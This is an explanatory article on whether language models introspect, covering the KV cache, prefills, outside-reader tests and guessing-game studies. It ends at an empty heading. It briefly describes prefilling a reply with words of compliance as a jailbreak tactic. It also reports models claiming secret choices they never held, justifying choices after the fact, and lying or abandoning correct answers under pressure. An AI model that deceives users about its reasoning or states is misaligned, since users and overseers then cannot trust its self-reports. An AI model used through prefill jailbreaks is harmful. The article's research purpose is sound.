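# Reading One's Own Output versus Accessing Earlier Internal States in Language Models

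## How earlier words and earlier activations reach a later answer

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it, including what it has already written. When somebody asks a model about its own earlier reply, that reply is part of the input, so the model may answer correctly from the words alone, as anyone with the transcript could. But the model also keeps some of the numbers it computed while processing those words, and these can hold information that never appeared in the text.

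Researchers who study introspection in language models try to tell whether a model's answer about itself comes from reading its own output or from its earlier internal states. The distinction matters in practice because people routinely ask models why they deleted a file, whether they were unsure, or whether they meant what they wrote. Answers based on the transcript add little to what an attentive reader could work out, but answers that draw on earlier internal states might add a good deal. Developers could use those answers to check a model's conduct or to detect words that someone else had inserted into the conversation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found signs of such access in several models made by the AI company Anthropic, but called the capacity highly unreliable. How much such findings show depends on which paths inside the model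 connect an earlier computation to a later answer.

### Tokens, sampling and the context

A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The context is all the tokens the model receives when it computes the next one. The model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a figure from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (2026), the model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller shares for other words. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. This step is called sampling. If the software draws "all", it appends the token to the context and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" now gets 0.77.

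Sampling takes place outside the network. The network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and separate code picks one. A user can often set a temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw; at temperature zero the code takes the most probable token. The network then receives only the chosen token as new input, without the temperature, the random number or the tokens that weren't chosen.

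### Layers, attention and the cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model used in several studies of self-recognition, has 80. Hugging Face's explanatory page *J-Space* describes what passes through the stack. Each token position has one vector, called the residual stream, which is usually several thousand numbers long. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each vocabulary item, then converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers call the numbers at a given layer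 and position activations.

A layer has two parts. A feed-forward part works on each position by itself. The attention part moves information between positions, and it does so by a kind of lookup. From the residual stream at the current position the layer computes a query, a vector that encodes what sort of information would be useful there. From the residual stream at each earlier position, and at the current one, it computes a key, which encodes what that position has to offer, and a value, which is the content to hand over. The layer scores each key against the query, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current residual stream:

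$$\text{update}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} \propto \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. (Real layers run many such lookups side by side, called heads, and pass the sum through one more learned map.) The index $i$ never exceeds $t$, so a position can draw on the past and never on the future.

Earlier positions never depend on later ones, so their keys and values do not change as the text grows. The software stores them in the KV cache and computes only the newest position at each step. The cache holds an entry for every layer at every position, so its size grows with the number of layers times the context length. When a user asks about a reply from several hundred tokens back, the attention heads that process the question read keys and values that the model computed while producing that reply, or just before it began.

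So cached keys and values survive from one token to the next, along with the text. The belief that only the text survives is common enough that, in experiments described in the online post *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, the researchers gave the model a document explaining how information flows through the cache, "despite misconceptions to the contrary". The document summarised an earlier post on the subject by the writer known as Janus. Keys and values are projections of the residual stream, though, so a head cannot pass on anything its projections leave out.

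The cache saves computation but stores nothing that the tokens and the model's weights (its learned parameters) do not already determine. If a service discards the cache and reruns the conversation later, the same model on the same tokens produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences. If tokens are removed, as when a chat system deletes a model's written reasoning between turns, their cached entries are removed too. An experimenter can, however, change the cache without changing the text. *Latent Introspection* (2026) added a vector representing a concept to the model's activations only while the cache for the first turn was being built, then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. Any trace of the concept could reach the answer only through the cached entries.

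### Chat roles and prefills

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin show the context for a question about the capital of France: a marker that opens the system's instructions, the instructions, a marker that opens the user's turn, and the question. The chat software adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. On the next turn, the model receives the whole conversation again, including the assistant's earlier replies in order.

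The assistant's marker doesn't guarantee that the model sampled the text after it, because whoever assembles the context can write anything there. Text that someone else places at the start of a reply, or as the whole of one, is a prefill. An older guide for developers, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends prefills for skipping preambles, forcing a format and keeping a role-play character consistent. The model continues from the point where the supplied text stops. Lindsey notes that prefills are also a common jailbreak tactic, in which a user opens the reply with words of compliance so that the model goes on to fulfil a request it would otherwise refuse.

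According to Anthropic's current *Prompting best practices* guide, Claude 4.6 models and their successors return an error if a request ends in a partly written assistant message. Earlier models still accept one, and developers can still add assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. A researcher can therefore give a recent Claude model a complete past reply that it never wrote and ask about it on the next turn, but cannot write the opening of the model's next reply. To resume an interrupted response, Anthropic now advises developers to quote the unfinished text in the user's message, where a model may well treat it differently than it would in an assistant message.

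### Reading, recomputing, retrieving

Suppose a prompt gives a sentence about an art gallery and asks for the one word that comes to mind. The assistant's turn contains "bread", and the user then asks whether the assistant meant to say that. Lindsey's prefill experiment has this form. A model could reach a correct "no" by any of three routes.

The model could judge from the transcript that "bread" looks like a slip, because bread has nothing to do with galleries and people seldom answer that way. A different model or a person could do this equally well with the same transcript and general knowledge of how conversations go.

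The model could recompute its answer. Attention heads processing the user's question would attend to the earlier sentence and request, later layers would work out what the model would have answered, and the model would compare the result with "bread". This relies on the model's own dispositions, which an outside reader would have to guess, but a second copy of the same model could do it from the transcript alone.

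The model could also retrieve the prediction it had already made. At the last position before the reply, the residual stream had to hold something like a forecast of the next word, because the model computed the word's probabilities from it. Part of that forecast stays in the cache. Lindsey calls it the model's prior "intention" because the software samples the assistant's words from the model's predictions. He suggests that attention might compare the word with the forecast. The word in the transcript would supply the query, the earlier forecast would supply the key, and a good match would raise the attention weight. He does not claim to have found such a circuit.

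Lindsey treats recomputing and retrieving as the two ends of a spectrum, because a head can attend to any representation between the raw input and a nearly finished prediction. For example, a model might read from the cache that the sentence concerned visual art and that the user wanted a single noun, then recompute the rest. Whether that model retrieved or recomputed its answer may not be clear-cut, so the better question is how far the earlier computation had progressed where the later one read from it.

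A model may also compare its forecast with the actual word at different times. It may compute how badly the word fits as soon as the word arrives, at that word's position, and store the result for later use. Or it may keep the forecast and the word separately in the cache and compare them only when the user asks. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports evidence that Llama-3.1-70B makes the late comparison when it gives explicit verdicts about prefills, and that it also has a separate, automatic response to badly fitting words.

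### Later positions can read only from lower layers

In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) note that when a standard transformer computes a representation at layer $l$, it can use representations of the past only from layers $l' < l$. Later positions can therefore use a layer's earlier activations only in higher layers.

In an 80-layer model, layers 61 to 80 at later positions can access a prediction that forms at layer 60 just before the reply. That leaves 20 layers to retrieve the prediction, compare it with the word that was written, and reach a judgment. A prediction complete by layer 40 leaves 40 layers. No later position can access the output of layer 80, from which the model computes its probabilities. If the model assigned a word a probability of 0.4, it therefore can't retrieve that number later, only the activations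 from earlier layers that led to it.

Information moves up at least one layer each time it passes from one position to another, so a relay through intermediate tokens eventually runs out of layers, however long the text is. Information at the top layer can return to the bottom only through the sampled token, which the model reads back in as an embedding. This channel is narrow, because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it has several thousand components.

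Fan and colleagues showed that the limit lowers accuracy on tasks that need a running record. They trained small transformers to follow a series of 100 steps and turns on a grid and report the final position. The standard design reached 68% accuracy. A modified design, in which every layer can read a blend of all layers from earlier positions, reached 100%. On short programs that repeatedly change the values of three variables, the standard design scored 33.7% and the modified one 99.1%. Doubling the standard model from four layers to eight raised its score only to 47.4%. These were toy problems and shallow networks. A chat model's forecast of its own next word is a very different case, because one attention step might be enough to retrieve it. Still, the results show that a transformer can compute something and be unable to build on it later.

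### No mark of authorship

The other limit is more severe, and adding layers does not remove it. The activations at the last position before the reply depend on the tokens up to that point and on the model's weights. The model finishes computing them before the software samples a word or an experimenter inserts one, so they are the same in both cases.

If the model samples "painting" in one conversation and an experimenter types "painting" into the assistant's turn of an otherwise identical one, the network receives the same token at the same position after the same marker, so the activations that follow are the same too. No activation records that the model produced the word. The assistant's marker is the closest thing in the context to a signature, but it is there whoever wrote the word.

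A model can have a stored intention for a reply it never wrote. When it reads a finished transcript that someone else wrote, it computes a forecast of the assistant's reply at the end of each user turn, just as it would if it were about to reply. Likewise, if a user switches to a different model halfway through a conversation, the new model computes its own forecasts for the replies the previous model wrote.

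The model has information about how well a word fits the prediction it made before that word. If a user asks whether the model wrote the word and it answers from internal evidence, it is judging that fit. Whether the fit is evidence of authorship depends on who else might have supplied the word and how they chose it.

### What a perfect judge could conclude

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. After the sentence about the gallery, a model gives "painting" a probability of 0.4 and "bread" 0.0001. Half the time, an experimenter lets the model answer, with the software sampling at temperature one. The other half, the experimenter replaces the answer with a word picked at random from a list of 50, each equally likely, that includes both words.

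The usual measure of how badly a token fits is its surprise, $S = -\ln p$, in units called nats. "Painting" has a surprise of $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$ nats and "bread" one of $-\ln 0.0001 \approx 9.21$. Now imagine an ideal observer who knows the model's probabilities, the experimenter's list and the even odds. If the model gives a word probability $p$ and the experimenter picks it with probability $q$, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the word was the model's own at

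$$\frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Here $q = 1/50 = 0.02$. The result is $0.4/0.42 \approx 0.95$ for "painting" and $0.0001/0.0201 \approx 0.005$ for "bread". The break-even point is $p = 0.02$, which corresponds to a surprise of 3.91 nats.

The observer is as good as any judge can be and still makes two kinds of mistake. One time in 50 the experimenter's draw is "painting", and the observer puts it down to the model. Nobody could do better, because an inserted word that the model was likely to produce leaves nothing to detect. And about one time in 10,000 the model itself samples "bread", and the observer calls it an insertion. An unlucky sample looks exactly like tampering. (Whether the model "meant" the word in that case is a fair question. It produced the word, but its forecast favoured others, so "no, that was an accident" would be a reasonable reply about a word that was in fact its own.)

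If the other 48 words on the list also have a probability of 0.0001 each, and the rest of the model's probability lies on words outside the list, the observer errs on 2% of insertions and 0.49% of the model's own answers, and is right about 98.8% of the time overall. The observer does this well because the experimenter mostly inserts words that the model would rarely produce. If the experimenter instead drew each insertion from the model's own probabilities, $q$ would equal $p$ for every word, the formula would always return one half, and the observer could do no better than chance.

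The result also depends on the even odds. If only one reply in 100 were an insertion, the chance that the model had produced the same "bread" would be about one in three. A real model has no access to the list or the odds, and a question such as "did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" may raise its estimate of the chance that something went wrong.

Without knowing $q$, a judge can still compare a word's surprise with the expected surprise at that point, which is the entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$. When a model samples text from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy, and Asvin G. and Lindsey use this to define a relative excess surprise, $(S-H)/H$. If the remaining probability in the invented example falls evenly on 60 words, the entropy is about 3.2 nats. The surprise of "bread", 9.21, is far above that, and the surprise of "painting" is well below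 it. Where the model is nearly certain of the next token, entropy is close to zero, and even a word with a probability of 0.05 would stand out.

Evidence also adds up over a longer passage, since the logarithm of $p/q$ for the whole is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. If another writer inserts 20 tokens, each only twice as likely under that writer's habits as under the model's, no single token looks odd, but the 20 together are about a million times as likely under the other writer's habits. A long insertion in a foreign style should therefore be much easier to catch than a single well-chosen word.

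Reading, recomputing and retrieving each supply an estimate of $p$ for this calculation, but from different sources. An outside reader would also think "bread" absurd, so a model's rejection of it doesn't show which method the model used. "Museum" is a better test. Suppose it is another word on the list, and this model gave it a probability of 0.0001, while a reader would think it a natural answer and guess 0.2. The reader's estimate gives a probability of $0.2/0.22 \approx 0.91$ that the model wrote the word, while the model's own probability gives 0.005. If the model reliably denies writing words like "museum", it is using something closer to its own forecast than to a reader's guess. Recomputing and retrieving would both lead to that denial, because the same weights applied to the same tokens give the same forecast. Only changing the stored activations while keeping the words the same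 can distinguish the two.

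## What would show that a model is doing more than reading its own text

Researchers disagree about whether a model is introspecting when it reads its own reply and correctly infers something about how it produced that reply. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, hold that this can be introspection. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", described this as simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Both answers were right, although the network never receives the temperature as an input.

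Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process connects the two. The elephant case qualifies because the temperature affected the sentence, the model reasoned about the sentence, and that reasoning led to the answer. In a contrasting case, Gemini Pro 1.5 was asked to write a poem and describe its creative process. It listed six steps and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. This case fails because the model was most likely imitating human accounts of writing in its training data, with no causal process connecting its account to what it computed. Their definition therefore excludes invented accounts but allows a model to infer its internal states from its own text.

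The paper acknowledges that any model could take over another's conversation and describe the other model's earlier states as its own. As a partial remedy, the researchers asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single reply. This guarantees that one model wrote both, but the judgment still comes from reading the text.

### Privileged access and internality

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake up, and asks whether they have a fever. The person reads it and answers correctly. The fever helped cause the answer, but intuitively this isn't introspection.

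Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge. The temperature report doesn't qualify, because anyone could prompt Gemini and read the sentence about elephants. Song and colleagues set this standard because introspection would be useful as a replacement for outside evaluators, and a self-report that an outside evaluator could match wouldn't serve that purpose.

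Defining introspection by comparison with a third party has two odd consequences. A report could stop being introspective because somebody invented a probe that needs less computation, even if the model hadn't changed. And a third party running a copy of the model on the same transcript would get the same answer with the same amount of computation. In practice, researchers compare a model with different models, so "privileged access" in their results means an advantage over those models.

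Lindsey sets four conditions, the first of which is that the model's description of its state must be accurate. The second is that the description must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to is accurate but ungrounded. The third is internality, which requires the state to influence the description by a route that doesn't pass through the model's sampled outputs. Gemini's temperature report is accurate and grounded but doesn't meet the third condition. Neither does a model's report that a user has jailbroken it, if the model infers this from its own strange replies.

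Lindsey's fourth condition, metacognitive representation, requires a model to register a fact about its state before or while reporting it. Suppose experimenters stimulate neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" because of the question, then say "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is true, but before finishing it, the model had no internal representation of the thought as a thought. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this condition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar demand and treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a state passed a threshold. The report would be correct and caused by the state, but the rule would not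 be monitoring the state as such. It would still be reading activations, though, so grounding and internality can settle whether a model has access to its earlier states without the fourth condition.

Whether a model uses an internal route is also a separate question from whether it has privileged access. A model that rejects "bread" by consulting a cached forecast uses an internal route but has no advantage over an ordinary reader. A model might recognise its own turns of phrase better than other models can, because its weights hold those habits, even if it relies entirely on the text.

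### People as readers of their own behaviour

Comșa and Shanahan defend their permissive definition partly by comparison with people. Some theories hold that people discern their own mental states in much the same way as they discern other people's. A well-known version is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s and 1970s. Bem proposed that when internal cues are weak or ambiguous, people infer their attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, as an onlooker would. To support this, he described a participant's behaviour in a classic attitude experiment to onlookers, whose guesses about the participant's attitude followed the same pattern as the participants' own reports.

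In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. By sleight of hand, the experimenter then gave them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness. Wu repeated the design with 50 people who were choosing the better of two AI-written answers, and they noticed 9% of 200 swaps. Some who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory, in which a trace of the earlier choice affects what people say even though they don't notice the swap.

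Wu also tried a version on 15 language models. Each model chose between two answers, and the next message matter-of-factly credited it with the opposite choice. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. When the first reply contained only a label with no reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. This test differs from the human experiment because the model could look up its real choice in the conversation, whereas the people had only their memories. A closer analogue would edit the model's earlier reply.

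Other results fit Bem's picture better. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tends to stick to its first answer if it can see it. This bias disappeared when the experimenters told the model that the visible answer came from a different model. It then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), models justified the sampled choice already in the conversation, and the reasons they gave need not have caused that choice.

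### The outside-reader test

Bem's onlookers had the same information about the behaviour as the people explaining it, except for those people's inner states. Researchers make the same comparison with language models by giving a second model the transcript, asking it the same question about the first, and comparing the two models' accuracy. If the second model does as well, the first model's answer is not evidence that it used anything beyond the text. This doesn't prove that the first model ignored its internal states, which may have agreed with the text.

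Song and colleagues applied the test to temperature, using two GPT-4-series models and two Gemini models. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models then judged the temperature of sentences that they or the other models had written. They did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on the others'.

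The tie at chance level is informative because the model that wrote the sentence could have done better. At a temperature of 1.5, the software picks unlikely words more often than the model's own probabilities would suggest, so the average surprise of the text exceeds the entropy. A model that could read its stored predictions would have evidence of this that another model lacks, though a single sentence provides little of it. None of the four models showed any sign of using this evidence.

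An outside reader can be much simpler than a language model. In a design by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), experimenters label sentences according to a pattern in a model's activations, show the model a few labelled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Success can look like evidence that the model has access to its activations, but Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and these matched or beat the model. When they based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

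*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known version of the test. Models had to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, without written reasoning. One question asked what the second character of the model's reply would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The team then compared the prediction with the model's actual reply when given the prompt separately. Before any special training, GPT-4o got 32.6% of such questions right, about as many as it would have by always guessing the most common answer. After the team fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose to 49.4%.

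They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. The results for the two main models, on prompts from data sets that neither had seen in training, were:

| Model whose replies were the target | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is generally the stronger model but still predicted Llama less well than Llama predicted itself. In a separate analysis, more training examples didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. The team also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them answering questions about GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

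The advantage was under one percentage point for GPT-3.5. Models couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user who doubted its answer (76.5% to 74.5%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked about the mountain would first compute the word it would have written, perhaps "Fuji", then extract its second letter, "u", all in one pass through its layers. This would explain why models have trouble with long replies, which don't fit in one pass. The skill would then depend on recomputing. The question is hypothetical, so the conversation contains no earlier reply and no stored intention to retrieve. Even a perfect score would be evidence about a model's access to its own dispositions, not to its earlier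 states.

### Whether similarity explains the advantage

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it might predict itself best without having any special access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to remove this effect. They used 21 openly available models, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. For pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical, they measured each model's preference directly:

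$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" compares two measures on pairs of sentences. ΔDirect is the difference between the log probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences. ΔMeta is how strongly the model favours one answer over the other when asked which sentence is better. The paper correlates every model's ΔMeta with every model's ΔDirect. If models had privileged access, a model's answers would match its own probabilities better than the model's similarity to other models would predict.

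The researchers found no such effect. A model's answers matched the probabilities of very similar models about as well as they matched its own, and the correlations never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on word prediction, which included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that Binder's team saw an advantage because the team fine-tuned its models for the task and didn't control for similarity between models.

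The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Binder's models were also poor at self-prediction before fine-tuning. And if a model predicts itself by simulation, a very similar model that simulated itself would get nearly the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fits this reading. Of the models fine-tuned to explain a target model's internal workings, the target itself did best, even against more capable models, and the others did better the more they resembled it.

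Later studies have had mixed results. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that models predict themselves better than other models do, even without fine-tuning (p = 0.021), on tasks such as naming the fifth word of a reply in advance. The comparison didn't adjust for how similar the models were to each other. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, but similarity could explain this result too. In contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on claims about themselves and about each other, and each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself.

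*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested more realistic behaviour, such as lying under pressure or abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. When models were given a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions of how often they would do such things correlated at 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. The newer models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were better at predicting how AI assistants in general behave but no better at identifying their own tendencies. So the clearest advantages models have over outside readers are for short replies that a model could compute in one pass, and simulation is enough to explain those.

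### What an intervention must change and hold fixed

Even a well-controlled outside-reader test cannot distinguish a model that retrieves its earlier activations from one that recomputes them from the text. The tokens before a reply fully determine the activations that the model computed just before the reply began. A model that answers from the word in its reply and those activations could therefore agree on every transcript with one that answers from the word and the earlier tokens.

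An experimenter can distinguish retrieval from recomputation by replacing $h(x)$ with another state $h'$ while leaving $x$ and $w$ unchanged. The stored activations then hold a forecast that the text would not have produced. A model that recomputes the forecast from the text should answer as before, while a model that retrieves it should answer according to the altered forecast. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" uses this design.

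The text, weights and question must be the same in both conditions, and the experimenter must stop altering activations before the model starts on the question. Otherwise the alteration could change the answer directly, without the model using anything it had stored. The representation of the user's request should also stay intact. A model that recomputes its forecast reads the request through cached activations, so if the change spreads there, the recomputed forecast changes too, and the experiment can no longer distinguish this model from one that retrieves its earlier forecast. The experimenter should therefore make the change as close to the reply as possible, in layers where the forecast has already formed. Even then, a positive result shows only that the model read something from those layers, which may have been a half-finished forecast.

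The change must also be specific, because adding almost any vector might disturb a model enough to make it answer "yes" more often. Putting "museum" into the forecast shouldn't make the model accept "bread". Adding the "bread" vector after the word shouldn't have the same effect as adding it before, since no intention can be stored after the fact.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that a model can report its internal states accurately without accessing them. They fine-tuned small models to report quantities such as how active a single neuron had been at a given word. On ordinary text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. The team then overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running and asked again. For late-layer neurons at words some way before the question, the reports tracked the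 new value no better than chance. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals correlated with it, a shortcut the team calls causal bypass. The reports followed the altered value well only for early-layer neurons at words close to the question, with correlations as high as 0.86.

Tang and colleagues fixed most of this by training on altered values as well, so that a model had to report whatever number the team had put there. They require a model to do well on both natural and altered values. A model that does well on natural values and badly on altered ones is bypassing the state, while one that does well only on altered values may just be detecting that something is abnormal. For a prefilled word, a model should accept "bread" after an experimenter plants it in the forecast. With nothing planted, it should also disown words like "museum" that a reader would expect but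 the model would not have chosen. Passing the planted-word test doesn't guarantee passing the other. Even in the models they trained to do both, the attention heads that carried natural values only partly overlapped with those that carried planted ones.

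## What models do in ordinary use: guessing games, slips and removed reasoning

Users can't swap a model's stored activations from a chat window, but ordinary conversations still give some evidence about what a model keeps from one message to the next. The clearest case is a guessing game, in which the model claims to have picked something and the player asks about a choice that appears nowhere in the transcript. If the model did make a choice, it must either retrieve it from earlier activations or work it out again.

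### Twenty questions without an object

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chat model answering the questions makes up each answer to fit its earlier ones, without committing to an object. At any point many objects fit, and the paper describes the model as holding all of them "in superposition", meaning a distribution over possibilities that each new answer narrows.

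Anyone can test this if the interface has a button for regenerating a reply. The player gives up and asks what the object was, and the model names something that fits all its answers. When the player regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game for school and undergraduate classes. It compares the model's play to a "surprise" version of the game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the players don't agree on a word beforehand and each answer only has to fit the earlier ones.

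Regenerating a reply repeats only the sampling, from the same activations, so if those activations strongly favoured one object, nearly every regenerated reply would name it. Getting the same object every time is less conclusive than getting different ones, because the model might have settled on the object at the start or might arrive at the same one each time it is asked.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* makes a stronger argument that doesn't depend on how the answers vary. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every game has the same tokens and therefore the same cache contents. If one game later ends in "3" and another in "7", the difference arose when the software sampled the final answer, after the model had claimed to have chosen. The cache could still hold a preference for one number, but it would be the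 same number in every game.

A secret can vary between games, then, only if some sampled token records it. In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues mention two ways to do this. The system could write the object down in an internal monologue hidden from the user, or put it into the visible dialogue in code. Either way, the model would later be reading its own text.

### Tests of a hidden number

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* tests two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, on the "DONE" game with ten numbered options. When later asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers across all ten. When the conversation itself stated the secret choice, for example option 8, they gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to that option. They also correctly named the item behind the number in all 160 cases.

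Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models without asking them to reveal anything. Each conversation told the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, contained an acknowledgement that it had done so, and then asked about one number: "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" The team ran 200 such conversations for each of the ten numbers. If a model holds one number and answers honestly, exactly one of the ten questions deserves a "yes". Whatever number it tends to pick, its chances of saying "yes" must therefore add up to one:

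$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{the user asks about } i) = 1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less. They agreed that they had a number in mind, then said "no" to nearly every guess. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were judging how likely a guess is to be right, which makes "no" the safe reply because nine guesses in ten are wrong.

A model with no number in mind could pass this test by saying "yes" to each question one time in ten, which would make its total exactly one. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to one, with a total of 1.085, and said "yes" to 7 about 60% of the time. But its total was 2.18 when the range had three numbers and 0.08 when it had twenty, which can't happen if the model holds a single number and answers truthfully. At a temperature of 0.1 with ten numbers, it said "yes" to 7 in about 90% of trials and rarely to anything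 else. A person who always picks seven would answer in much the same way, but a model could also produce this pattern by recomputing the same favourite in each conversation.

In a second game, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini had to think of an object and compare it with others, for instance by saying whether it was heavier than an elephant. A trial ended when no object could fit all the answers so far, or after 250 questions. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials, while GPT-4o finished 13.5% of its trials without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still finished only 27.5% of trials, so most of the contradictions need some other explanation, such as errors in comparing objects.

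In the team's last experiment, a number trick, the user tells the model to think of four numbers, then gives a series of instructions for duplicating, moving and discarding them. If the instructions are followed correctly, the last number left always equals one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, most models almost never gave two matching numbers, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, did so 26% of the time. Some reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they reply, did far better, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 96.7%. Success doesn't require any memory of the opening turn, because a model can generate four numbers when the final question arrives and apply the instructions to them. Huang and colleagues also credit the written reasoning, which they call an architectural bypass.

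Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked a model's supposed secret choice through a whole guessing game. The model received ten numbers or ten named things, indexed from 0 to 9, and was told to pick one secretly. A second model asked yes/no questions. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the first model in the copy for the index of its target, and continued the original game without that question.

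The answers changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o changed its target at 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with named things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its target at every turn with numbers but at only 12% of turns with named things. For two of the three models tested both with and without reasoning, turning it on made the results worse in the number game, which the team suggests was because the models overthought a simple task. The team couldn't set the temperature to zero for some of the reasoning versions, so sampling may account for part of the difference.

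Luo and colleagues describe these shifts as drift in an internal belief. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* objects that the question about the index adds new text, so the answer shows only what the model favours after reading the question. In that paper's runs, answers to repeated probes changed when the context contained no written choice, and the changes nearly vanished when it did. The objection seems right. Luo's figures are good evidence that the models had no stable choice, but they don't show that a model first held one target and then switched to another.

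Luo's team also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B with a penalty for departing from its first answer about the target. The rate at which the model changed that answer fell from 37% to 14%, but it still contradicted itself somewhere in every dialogue. Its answers about the target had become more stable, while its other answers still did not all fit any single target.

### When a model can keep a secret

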